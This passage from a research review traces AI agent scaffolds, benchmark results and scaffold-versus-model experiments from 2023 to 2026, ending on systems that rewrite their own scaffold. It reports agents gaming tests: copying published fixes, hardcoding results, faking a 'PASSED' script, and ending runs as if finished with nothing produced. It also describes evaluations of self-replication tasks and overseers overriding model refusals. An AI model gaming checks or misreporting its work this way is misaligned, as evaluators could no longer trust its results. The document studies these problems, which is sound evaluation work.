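These are the strongest results for the loop from 2023, because performance changed so much while the model stayed the same. But the scaffold could not make up for a weak model. Voyager found less than a fifth as many items when GPT-3.5 wrote the programs. Minecraft also suited the method unusually well. The game reported the character's surroundings as text, programs ran within seconds, failed attempts had only minor consequences, and GPT-4's training data included a great deal about Minecraft.

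### Twelve tasks on real computers

METR, then called ARC Evals, wanted to know how close agents were to earning money, obtaining computing power and copying themselves without human help. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents on twelve tasks that they considered easier than these goals. Three agents used GPT-4 and one used Claude. The simplest agent could run commands and write down its reasoning, while the others could also browse the web and give work to subagents. Each agent tried each task once.

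| Task | Agents that completed it | Agents that partly completed it |
|---|---|---|
| Find a password in a computer's files | 4 | 0 |
| Make a phone call through an online service | 2 | 0 |
| Find a vote count on Wikipedia | 2 | 0 |
| List the BBC's ten most-read articles | 1 | 2 |
| Install an open language model on a rented server | 0 | 1 |
| Seven other tasks | 0 | 0 |

Nine runs succeeded, all on short tasks that mostly involved finding one thing or using one service. The agents often wrote sensible plans and carried out many of the steps, then failed when something unexpected happened. One agent wrongly treated its login details for the phone service as invalid. Another made up the names and email addresses of a company's new employees. For one of the four agents, more than half of the failed runs ended in a repetitive loop.

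Some errors made the rest of a run useless without stopping it. One task required a message tailored to a particular student, who had agreed to take part in the test. The main agent asked a subagent to research the student but did not name the student's university. The subagent researched someone else with the same name, and the main agent used the results to personalise the message. The run continued through more than a hundred actions and over a dozen subtasks, until the agent got stuck clicking the wrong part of a web page.

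No later step caught the mix-up, because the subagent's findings looked fine on their own. Better research skills would not have helped the subagent, which lacked the one detail it needed to tell the two people apart. The scaffold could easily have checked for the error by showing the model the original task alongside the research and having it compare the two universities. Kinniment and colleagues found that agents often left important information out of messages to subagents, apparently without accounting for its absence from a fresh context window.

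People watched every run. They approved actions that could affect the outside world, fixed browser faults, and edited the text when a model refused a task so it would continue. In the run about the student, the model refused ten times, about 6% of its actions. The overseers gave no information about how to do the tasks, so the scores reflect what the agents could work out for themselves after any refusals were overridden.

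One developer later repeated much of the test with a new GPT-4 agent that could run commands and use a browser. *Reproducing ARC Evals’ recent report on language model agents* lists five tasks as completed, one as partly completed, three as failed and three as not attempted. The new agent completed every task that any of the original agents had completed, and it also set up a Bitcoin wallet. In the partly completed task, it sent a photo of three dogs to an image-recognition service, then misread the reply and concluded there was one dog.

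The agreement makes it unlikely that bad luck or a faulty scaffold caused the original failures on the hard tasks. It is weaker evidence about the exact scores, because the developer ran the agent on a laptop, gave it fewer accounts, reworded a task the model had refused, and seems to have tried some tasks several times.

Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results set no upper limit on what the same models could do in better scaffolds, and that the next generation of models might do far better. They already had a small sign of this, since the released version of GPT-4 completed a few more tasks than an early version in nearly the same scaffold. The main difference between the two versions was further training.

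### GAIA in 2025 and 2026

By October 2025, agents could answer most GAIA questions. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a Princeton University project that runs different models through shared scaffolds and records their costs. Its first analysis covered 21,730 runs on nine benchmarks and cost about $40,000. The table compares the 2023 scores with some from *GAIA Benchmark*, a results page from the same project.

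| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | All levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-GPT with GPT-4, 2023 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | about 5% |
| GPT-4 with chosen plugins, 2023 | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | about 15% |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 73.6% | 62.8% | 38.5% | 62.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high reasoning | 67.9% | 64.0% | 57.7% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4, high reasoning | 71.7% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 64.8% |
| People, 2023 | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 92% |

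A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 70.9% with high reasoning, according to Princeton University's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 High (September 2025)*. The test cost $180, or about $1.09 per question, and no person chose the tools. The two Claude agents in the table ran in a general-purpose scaffold, while the GPT-5 agent ran in one designed for web research, according to Princeton University's *HF Open Deep Research*. The scaffold considerably affects such scores, so the table does not rank the models themselves.

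Princeton also used a different question set, the 165 questions with published answers, whereas the 2023 scores cover all 466. Easier questions are unlikely to explain the rise, because the percentages in the results imply 53 questions at Level 1, 86 at Level 2 and 26 at Level 3, almost the same mix as in the full set. Small differences at Level 3 mean little, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15-point lead over Claude Opus 4 there comes from only four questions.

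Published answers are a more serious problem, since a model may have seen them in training or an agent may find them online. Kapoor and colleagues identified eight cases on AssistantBench, another test of web research, in which an agent found the correct answer in the published dataset or in a paper instead of doing the task. This part of their analysis did not include GAIA, so it does not measure how much the same shortcut raised GAIA scores.

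The newest scores are higher, but nobody at Princeton has confirmed them. In July 2026, Steel.dev, a website that collects results for agents, listed a top GAIA score of 92.36% for a system called OPS-Agentic-Search. The list does not show which questions the system answered, but the score probably comes from the 301 of GAIA's 466 questions whose answers remain secret, which makes simple copying less likely. The score matches 278 correct answers out of 301, and no whole number of correct answers to the 165 public questions would produce it.

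The reported score equals the human one, but development teams submit these results themselves and can keep adjusting a system until it does well. Steel.dev lists two versions of one Microsoft system, at 89.04% and 89.37%, a difference of a single question. Several leading systems also combine models from different companies, which makes them very different from the simple loop of 2023. According to Princeton University's *HAL*, the project has stopped adding new models to its leaderboard, so its series of independent scores does not cover the models of 2026.

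### From minutes to hours

METR's time horizons cover the same years with a measure that has no maximum score. The horizon comes from a curve that METR fits to an agent's results on tasks of known human length:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $T_{50}$ is the 50% horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about 270 times GPT-4's horizon, or eight doublings in a little over three years.

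A horizon of 3.5 minutes is consistent with the first agents' results. Looking up a vote count on Wikipedia takes a person a few minutes, and GPT-4 agents sometimes managed it. Level 2 questions in GAIA took people more than ten minutes, and Auto-GPT answered one of 245. Building a business would have taken a person months. Agents given such a goal were attempting a task thousands of times longer than those they could complete half the time, and a better to-do list was unlikely to close that gap.

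METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours. The horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and to estimate it METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that. The suite has few tasks that would take a person longer than a working day, and Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved most of those at least some of the time. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit, and the true horizon could be much longer. The tasks are also mostly about software, with clear instructions and results that a program can score, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the agent can do half of all the work that takes people two days.

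Slightly older models did less well on other long tests. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 32 projects, such as building a board game or researching a company, that need an average of 90 tool calls and a million tokens. Each project has up to five tasks, and later tasks build on earlier ones. The best model, GPT-5.2, earned 56.5% of the available points. Scores varied greatly between kinds of work. Claude Opus 4.5 earned 69% in research and 24% in code generation, where GPT-5.2 earned 51%.

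The agents achieved even these scores with more help than people in 2023 had hoped they would need. When an agent's work fell short, another model acted as the user and told it which requirements it had missed and why. Human experts who checked this feedback for Li and colleagues rated it highly consistent with their own. The feedback makes the test more like working for an attentive client, but it also gives the agent an outside check that someone with a vague goal could not provide.

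### A test of breadth

None of these benchmarks covers more than a small part of what people can do. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) tries to measure breadth directly. It defines general intelligence as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Drawing on a long-established psychological theory of human abilities, it divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, vision, hearing, speed and several kinds of memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

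Both models scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Self-prompting programs tried to add this ability with vector databases and saved files, but Hendrycks and colleagues regard very long context windows and searchable stores as workarounds that hide its absence. After a month at a company, a person has learned how it operates, whereas an agent has to find the right notes each time. A defender of scaffolds could reply that an employer cares whether the work is good, wherever the agent keeps its knowledge. Whether the zero is fair therefore depends on whether general intelligence is judged by breadth or by learning.

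The total also depends on weighting the ten areas equally. A system that was perfect in nine areas but could not store new memories would score 90%, yet it might be unable to do any job that requires learning about people and projects over time. GPT-5's result is more useful as a description of its uneven abilities than as a sign that it was 57% of the way to general intelligence. The result also dates from 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since.

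### What the scores leave out

A benchmark usually records whether an agent reached the right answer, but the steps the agent took can also harm the user. Kapoor and colleagues found agents using the wrong credit card to book a flight, a mistake that could cost the user hundreds of dollars. A test that gives zero for this also gives zero to an agent that admits it cannot find an answer, which costs the user almost nothing. GAIA avoids such harm by not requiring agents to post, book or upload anything, so a perfect score would not be evidence that an agent could do these things safely.

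Scores can also be too low for reasons that have little to do with ability. On three benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined closely, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. On one of them, an instruction not to guess led some models to withhold answers they had found. Other errors made scores too high. For example, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass a test. In a customer-service benchmark, the official scaffold's prompt contained examples from the test itself. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they had to discard the results.

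The same records provide some evidence that checking helps. Agents that verified their work, such as by writing tests or comparing sources, were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. This may be partly because easier tasks are also easier to check. Giving models more room to reason helped less reliably, leaving accuracy unchanged or lowering it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

Most importantly for the claims of 2023, a benchmark gives the agent its goal. GAIA questions are worded so precisely that each has only one right answer. Mialon and colleagues admit that this makes some of the wording unnatural, since a real user would leave much of it out. An agent answering these questions never has to decide what is worth doing or whether the work is finished, which are the decisions BabyAGI got wrong in its weather report.

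## Experiments that change the scaffold or the model and hold the other fixed

Models and scaffolds both changed between 2023 and 2026, so the rise in benchmark scores can't show how much each contributed. To separate their effects, researchers test several models in several scaffolds on the same tasks. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this with five models and four scaffolds in *Finding the Right Fit*. The table shows what percentage of 63 tasks each pairing solved. The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard jobs that an agent carries out by typing commands.

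| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1 | 34.9 | 30.2 | 41.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60.3 | 54.0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 41.3 | 42.9 | 31.8 | 41.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1 | 17.5 | 11.1 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 |

Only the scaffold changes along a row, and only the model changes down a column. Claude Opus 5 solved 36 tasks in OpenHands and 19 in Pi, while GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in OpenHands and 38 in Pi. Claude would therefore lead by 8 points on a leaderboard that used OpenHands, and GPT-6 Astra would lead by 30 points on one that used Pi.

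The score of model $m$ in scaffold $h$ can be split into four parts:

$$S_{m,h} = \mu + a_m + b_h + c_{m,h}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all pairings, $a_m$ is how far the model's own average lies from it, and $b_h$ is the same for the scaffold. The remainder, $c_{m,h}$, includes how well the model suits the scaffold. In the table, differences between models account for about 88% of the variance, differences between scaffolds for 2%, and the remainder for 10%. With only the top three models, the shares would have been 48%, 11% and 41%. Part of the remainder is chance, because each pairing's score counts one run per task. Even so, the apparent importance of the scaffold depends heavily on which models a researcher compares.

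Chance also inflates the gap between the best and worst scaffold. If three scaffolds are equally good and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score will exceed the lowest by about 5 points on average.

### Large differences between scaffolds

SWE-bench, the most common test in this research, gives an agent a problem report from a real software project and runs the project's tests on the agent's fix. In their survey of agent systems, *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026) list GPT-4o scores ranging from 23.2% to 38.8% depending on the scaffold. They call their table a synthesis, not a controlled experiment, so the teams behind the scores may also have allowed different numbers of attempts or spent different amounts.

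*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites larger gaps from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard. On a small selection of SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% in one scaffold and 34% in another. GPT-5 went from 46% to 12%, and the gap for o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, was nearly 48 points.

The better scaffold in these comparisons was SWE-Agent, which is built for repairing code and gives the model special commands for finding and editing it. The other was a generalist scaffold that uses the same prompts and tools on every benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues, who ran the leaderboard's first round, found that SWE-Agent beat the generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons. On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents try to reproduce the results of published research, a specialised scaffold beat the generalist in 9 of 12. The generalist cost less in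 20 of the 24 comparisons.

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) ran seven scaffolds with each of three models on 350 coding tasks, three times each, for 22,050 runs in total. The largest gap between scaffolds was 24.3 points, with Qwen 3.6-flash. The scaffold Hermes Agent had the highest average with all three models. With that many runs, such a consistent lead is unlikely to be chance, which suggests that some scaffolds are better than others for coding tasks like these.

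Coding tasks could be a special case, so it helps that Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, used GAIA's general research questions. He registered his hypotheses and analysis before collecting data, which makes it harder to select a striking result afterwards. He tested five models, three times per question, in three scaffolds:

1. A simple ReAct loop.
2. A team of three roles, in which a planner divides up the task, an actor carries out the parts, and a rater reviews the progress.
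3. A planner that writes a complete plan without using any tools, followed by an executor that receives the plan in a fresh prompt.

On GAIA's Level 2 questions, the gap between a model's best and worst scaffold was 6 points for GPT-5.5, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14 for Claude Opus 4.7, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The study is better known for a gap of 28 points, also for Opus 4.7, which leaves out runs that failed because of a software fault. The fault mostly affected the second and third scaffolds. Leaving those runs out is reasonable because the fault was unrelated to how the scaffolds work, but they may have been on harder questions. When Starace kept only questions that every pairing of model and scaffold had completed at least once, the gaps stayed close to the first set above, so 14 points is the safer figure for Opus.

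Even that smaller gap doesn't isolate the effect of the loop. The ReAct scaffold used a web browser from an existing test package, while the other two used a search tool, so some of the gap may come from the difference in tools. Starace had also planned to let the models reason at length before replying, but switched this off for all of them to control costs. A separate planning step probably helps a model more when it can't plan within a single call.

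Starace had predicted that better models would depend less on the scaffold, but the results did not support this. Haiku, the weakest of the three Claude models, had the largest gap on the easier questions, but on the harder ones, excluding the faulty runs, Opus gained the most from the more structured scaffolds.

The most dramatic result is on ARC-AGI-3, where GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% in a scaffold that also preserved its hidden reasoning between calls. The benchmark's games don't state their rules, so much of the work is forming and discarding guesses about them. A player who keeps only brief notes may have to repeat this work or forget why a guess failed. The richer scaffold removed a serious handicap, but both scores come from a model that could work out the rules, so they don't show how much the same scaffold would help a model that couldn't.

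### Small differences between scaffolds

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller effects on 642 coding tasks. It compares three models whose weights anyone can download. The mini-swe-agent scaffold has a single tool, which runs commands and stops any that take longer than 30 seconds. The Pi and OpenCode scaffolds add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files. The table gives the percentage of all tasks solved and, in brackets, the number solved from a set of 51 hard ones.

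| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 (43) | 96.6 (44) | 96.4 (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 (45) | 96.0 (41) | 97.7 (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9 (29) | 84.1 (21) | 91.6 (32) |

Changing the scaffold hardly mattered for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but it made a difference of 7.5 points for Inkling. Dan and colleagues then split the variance in whether individual runs succeeded. The task explained 31.7% of it, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29%, and the fit between model and scaffold 0.36%. The remaining 65% was unexplained variation between runs.

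These percentages make both the model and the scaffold look less important than they are. A single run either succeeds or fails, so most of its variance comes from the task and from luck. Suppose one model solves 40% of tasks and another solves 60%. Most users would consider that a large difference, but the choice of model would explain only 4% of the variance in individual results:

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.04.$$

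In this experiment, the model's 2.65% share corresponds to averages of 88.5% for Inkling, 96.2% for GLM-5.3 and 97.1% for Kimi K3. The scaffolds' averages ranged only from 92.2% to 95.2%. The ratio between the two shares, about nine to one, is therefore more informative than either share alone.

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. Changing the scaffold moved the success rate by 0 to 8 percentage points, and changing the model moved it by 4 to 10. With only 50 tasks, most of these differences could be noise. Token use varied far more. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, the OpenCode scaffold used about 1.15 million tokens per solved task, roughly 40 times as many as Goose, which used about 28,000. Some of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, but OpenCode also added much more text to the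 context at each step.

Vats and Golev gave all three scaffolds nearly the same instructions, including a shared guide to debugging and testing. This made the comparison of the software fairer, but it also removed one of the main ways scaffolds normally differ. Even so, the scaffolds may differ on some kinds of work in ways the average doesn't show. On the eight tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands succeeded in 69% of runs and the other two in 38%.

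Changing the scaffold made little difference to average scores in *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026), even though long professional tasks give the agent more files and steps to keep track of. The benchmark's 100 investment-banking tasks took bankers an average of five hours. Agents had to produce spreadsheets, slides and reports, and each piece of work was scored out of 100. Across three scaffolds, the average score ranged from 52.9 to 53.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 54.5 to 56.7 for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 took almost twice as long with the slowest scaffold as with the fastest, and its average score was lowest with the slowest.

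Telling the model more about banking did help. Scores rose significantly when Lau and colleagues added definitions, conventions and the expected layout to the prompt. A scaffold could supply this text automatically, and the gain would then count as a scaffold effect. But the gain would come from knowledge that bankers had written down, and the loop would be no better at finding the information it needed.

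*What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) compares changing the scaffold with running the same agent again. Each of three scaffolds was run twice on 400 spreadsheet tasks, and every run passed between 348 and 355 of them. Swapping the scaffold changed the result on 4.6% to 5.4% of tasks, while repeating a run with the same scaffold changed it on 3.8% to 5.8%. On DABstep, a harder set of data-analysis questions, swapping changed 17.0% to 18.7% of results and repeating changed 14.0% to 17.3%. Someone who compared only one run of each scaffold could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the scaffold's design.

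### Why the results disagree

The experiments that found small effects mostly compared mature, general-purpose scaffolds such as OpenCode, OpenHands and Goose. These all let the model run commands, read the results and try again, so it can usually find a way to complete the task. Effects tend to be large when a scaffold interferes with that process.

Li and colleagues found several examples of this in the records of individual runs. OpenHands stops an agent that keeps repeating the same failing action, to prevent endless loops. But Kimi K3 often left out a required part of its editing commands, and it sometimes repeated the error until the scaffold ended the run. OpenHands stopped 55 runs for repetition, 48 of them with Kimi, and only one of the 55 scored above zero. In one task, OpenHands stopped Kimi after it had designed its solution but before it had written any code. The same design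 passed in Pi and openJiuwen.

Pi set no default time limit on commands, so 34 runs got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. GPT-6 Astra mostly avoided this problem by setting its own limits. In openJiuwen, when a reply reached the maximum length, the scaffold kept the model's partial reasoning and asked it to continue. Of 100 runs that resumed this way, 48 went on to score above zero.

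These failures have little to do with reasoning about the task. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the share of runs that were operationally valid ranged from 25.6% to 96.1% for Kimi K2.7, depending on which of four scaffolds it used, but never fell below 94.4% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. If a scaffold prevents most of a model's runs from working properly, its score is very low and replacing it produces a large gain, but further improvements are harder to find once the scaffold works.

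Specialisation explains another part of the disagreement. SWE-Agent outperformed the generalist because people had designed its commands and prompts for repairing code. A specialised scaffold can raise a score by making decisions that the model would otherwise have to make. This helps with that task, but it is weak evidence that a loop can produce general intelligence, because people have to design a new scaffold for each kind of work.

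The choice of models also affects which factor looks larger. Zhang and colleagues argue that on long tasks, differences between scaffolds are often as large as differences between comparable leading models, and may be larger. In their main example, six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-Bench Pro when they shared a scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in that scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, its developer's programming agent. But the comparison includes only leading models, which are bound to have similar scores. Adding a weaker model would have widened the range between models without changing the gap between scaffolds.

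Zhang and colleagues say a grid of comparable models would refute their claim if the model accounted for more of the variance than the scaffold. SWE-Bench Pro V2 comes close to providing such a result. A defender could reply that Inkling is not comparable with the other two models, and that without it there is almost no difference between models. But without Inkling the scaffold's effect would also be very small, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold. The tasks were so easy for these two, the strongest models, that there was little room to detect an effect of either factor.

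Some scaffolds also work better with some models than with others, which averages hide. Kapoor and colleagues found that on a test of web browsing, Claude models did better in a scaffold called BrowserUse and OpenAI models did better in one called SeeAct. A developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for its model. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5 got its highest score in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra didn't get its highest score in OpenAI's Codex on any of them.

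### Faults in the coding tests

Many of these comparisons rely on SWE-bench or its successors, which have serious faults. The original tasks come from public software projects whose problems and solutions may be in a model's training data. Some problem reports contain the solution, and some tests accept wrong solutions. Early versions also gave the agent files that contained later changes to the project, including the correct fix.

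Dan and colleagues had to repair or remove 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which was meant to be a cleaner successor. The most common fault was in the grading software or the computer environment. In many other tasks, the tests required something that was not in the instructions, so an agent could follow the instructions correctly and still fail. The old grading program also rejected 44 runs because the agent had edited a file that the program needed to change.

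Agents could also pass without solving the problem. One leading model copied the published solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When Dan and colleagues blocked the site, the model passed only 237 of those tasks. They also wrote a program that changed none of the project's code and replaced the Python software in the test environment with a script that printed "PASSED". The old grading system gave the program full marks.

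Such faults can distort a comparison even when every scaffold faces the same tasks. A scaffold with a good web-search tool may score higher because it makes the answer easier to find, and that gain would disappear on a new problem. Dan and colleagues cut off internet access during the scaffold comparison, which removes this explanation for their results. However, they graded those runs in the environment the agent had used, not in a fresh copy as they did for their main results. Two of the scaffolds also installed a version of a programming tool that didn't match the grader's, which caused 13 failures.

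These problems weaken the evidence from older SWE-bench scores, including GPT-4o's, more than the evidence from the 2026 grids. They don't explain the large gaps on GAIA or ARC-AGI-3, which are different kinds of test.

### Models small enough for a home computer

A scaffold may matter more for a model that cannot manage a long task by itself. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents a scaffold for models with one to nine billion parameters, which are small enough to run on an ordinary graphics card. The scaffold limits how much text enters the context, blocks repeated actions, and checks that the required files exist before accepting the work as finished.

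The Mingbird scaffold earned an average of 0.886 of the available credit on 18 tasks, each run with four models, while three other scaffolds earned 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. The difference was largest for a model with about two billion parameters, which earned 0.821 in Mingbird and 0.271 in the best alternative. In the other scaffolds, this model stopped within two minutes in 53 of its 54 runs, often before producing anything, although each run had at least ninety minutes available.

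*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) also tested four models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five scaffolds. The Mingbird scaffold had the highest average score at every model size, leading the others by 0.075 to 0.819. Of 357 usable runs across all the scaffolds, 127 produced none of the required files, and 85 of those ended normally, as if the work were complete. Removing the rule against repeated actions lowered the smallest model's score by 0.411. This is a rare case in which researchers can trace a large gain to one simple part of a loop.

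The evidence about checking for completion is less consistent. In the first paper, switching off five of Mingbird's six final checks lowered the score by 0.152 on a separate set of tasks. In the second, switching off all six changed the average by no more than 0.117 at any size, which was within the margin of error. Wang and Huang had designed Mingbird around these checks and, to their credit, still reported this result. They also designed the tasks and the scoring, which may favour their scaffold in ways that are hard to see. Only two of their four preregistered comparisons remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

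The results show that a scaffold can turn a nearly useless small model into one that completes many simple jobs. They don't establish that the benefit always shrinks as models improve. Wang and Huang cite a comparison of ten models in which better models gained less from a more elaborate scaffold when repairing code but more on open-ended software projects. Starace's results for Claude Opus also suggest that a strong model can use structure that a weaker one can't, since a detailed plan doesn't much help a model that fails at the steps.

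### A stronger model in an unchanged scaffold

Replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 in Auto-GPT raised the number of household games it completed from 10 to 65. Few of the scaffold changes described above produced a gain nearly that large.

Later model replacements have brought gains of very different sizes. Lau and colleagues ran nine models through OpenCode on their banking tasks. GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on 70% of the tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was far better than Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Claude Opus 4.6 was not much better than Opus 4.5, because both put fixed numbers in spreadsheets where bankers expect formulas.

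On SWE-Bench Pro V2, replacing GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra in the same scaffold raised the share of solved tasks only from 95.5% to 96.9%. On the 51 hard tasks, the number solved rose from 42 to 46. GPT-5.6 Sol ran at a higher reasoning setting, which may have narrowed the difference. Inkling gained more from a change of scaffold, but it had much more room to improve.

METR reported in *Measuring the impact of post-training enhancements* (2024) that OpenAI's further training of GPT-4 had improved agents about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own improvements to the scaffold produced a smaller gain that could have been due to chance. Only the further training changed the model's weights, so studies that group both under "post-training enhancements" can make a loop seem responsible for gains that came from training.

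For a related reason, METR treats its time horizons as lower bounds on the length of task a model can complete. According to Starace, METR spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning the scaffolds for two of the models it tested and less on the others. Starace also cites results in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, with little effort to get the best out of the model, and 62.2% with a lot.

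Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for such gains. Suppose a model trained with an amount of computation $C$ scores $P(C)$ on a benchmark, and an improved scaffold raises its score to $P'$. The *compute-equivalent gain* is the number $k$ for which

$$P(kC) = P'.$$

If $k = 5$, the scaffold raised the score as much as training a similar model with five times the computation would have. Davidson and colleagues surveyed improvements from prompting, tools, scaffolds, methods for choosing among several answers, and further training on new data. They estimated that most were worth more than a fivefold increase in training computation, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

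Improving a scaffold is much cheaper than training a new model, so this gives some support to the hopes of 2023. The support is limited because $k$ applies only to the benchmark it comes from. A calculator could improve a model's multiplication as much as an enormous amount of training would, without improving its translation at all. The gains also can't simply be multiplied together, since two improvements may fix the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues based their estimates on published results rather than new experiments, and the models they covered are now several years old.

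### Whether a scaffold can make up for a weaker model

An older or weaker model has sometimes beaten a stronger one because it had a better scaffold. In the household games, PaLM-540B with ReAct and complete worked examples beat the newer GPT-4 in Auto-GPT. On the small selection of SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 scored 46% in SWE-Agent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 34% in the generalist scaffold and 68% in SWE-Agent. In both cases, the stronger model lost only when it was in a poor scaffold for the task.

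Li and colleagues' results let us compare a weaker model's best scores with stronger models' worst and best scores. The table shows the models' scores out of 100 on three benchmarks, including their scores in Claude Code and Codex.

| Tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro, best scaffold | Claude Opus 5, worst to best | GPT-6 Astra, worst to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| General computer use (TUA-Bench) | 62.6 | 58.2 to 68.9 | 61.0 to 66.4 |
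| Professional work (ALE-CLI) | 51.2 | 43.5 to 54.3 | 49.0 to 58.5 |
| Hard command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4) | 9.5 | 30.2 to 57.1 | 49.2 to 60.3 |

On the first two benchmarks, which give credit for partly finished work, DeepSeek V4 Pro in its best scaffold beat both stronger models in their worst, but it trailed them when all three used their best. On the hard command-line tasks, it scored far below both models whichever scaffold it used. The same limit appears on a smaller scale in the 51 hard tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, where Inkling solved 32 in its best scaffold and Kimi K3 solved 41 in its worst.

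A scaffold can therefore close a gap as large as a model generation if the stronger model has poor software around it, if both models can already do most of the work, or if people have built much of the method into the scaffold, as with the worked household games. In none of these experiments did a weaker model overtake a much stronger one on hard tasks when both had a good scaffold. The boldest hopes for GPT-4 depended on such a result, with better software making up for abilities the model lacked. However, these comparisons cover only scaffolds that people had already built, and a search through thousands of others might find a better one.

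## Systems that rewrite their own scaffold

People designed the scaffolds in those comparisons, but a scaffold is ordinary code, and language models can write code. A model could design a better scaffold, run inside it, and use it to design the next one. Since 2023, researchers have built systems that do at least part of this, although a typical run tries only dozens of new scaffolds.

### The search procedure

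*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) sets out a procedure that several of these systems share. In simplified form, it is:

```
archive = starting scaffolds and their scores
repeat for a fixed number of rounds:
    examples = choose entries from archive
    new      = model("write a better scaffold", examples)
    score    = run new on benchmark tasks
    add new and score to archive
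```

The benchmark acts as an external check, because a rewrite that sounds sensible but makes the agent worse gets a low score. In simplified notation, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, define the goal of the search as

$$H^* = \arg\max_{H}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,r(H, M, x)\,],$$

where $r$ is the score that model $M$ earns on task $x$ inside scaffold $H$. Only $H$ changes. The search sees only a sample of tasks, so it tends to pick a scaffold that was lucky on that sample, just as Gao's planner would tend to pick an overestimated plan.

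Each system has a *designer*, which writes the new scaffold, and a *worker*, the model that attempts tasks inside that scaffold. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues, 2023) and *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the designer's own scaffold could change during the run. The designer stayed fixed in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) and in the work of Lee and colleagues. None of the four changed any model's weights.

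| System | What the search rewrites | Designer | Worker | Size of a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STOP | A program that improves other programs, including itself | GPT-4, inside the latest version | GPT-4 | Up to 10 rounds |
| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | The function that defines how an agent answers | GPT-4, fixed scaffold | GPT-3.5 | 25 or 30 new agents |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The agent's own code, including its tools and workflow | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, inside an earlier version | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3-mini | 80 new agents; on SWE-bench, two weeks and about $22,000 |
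| Meta-Harness | A program that manages prompts, memory and retrieval | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, fixed scaffold | Various models | Typically about 60 scaffolds in a few hours |

### When a weak model improves its own improver

STOP starts with a short program called the seed improver. It takes some other program, asks the model for better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The quality of an improver $I$ is its average result over a set of tasks $D$,

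$$\hat{u}(I) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(u,s) \in D} u(I(u,s)),$$

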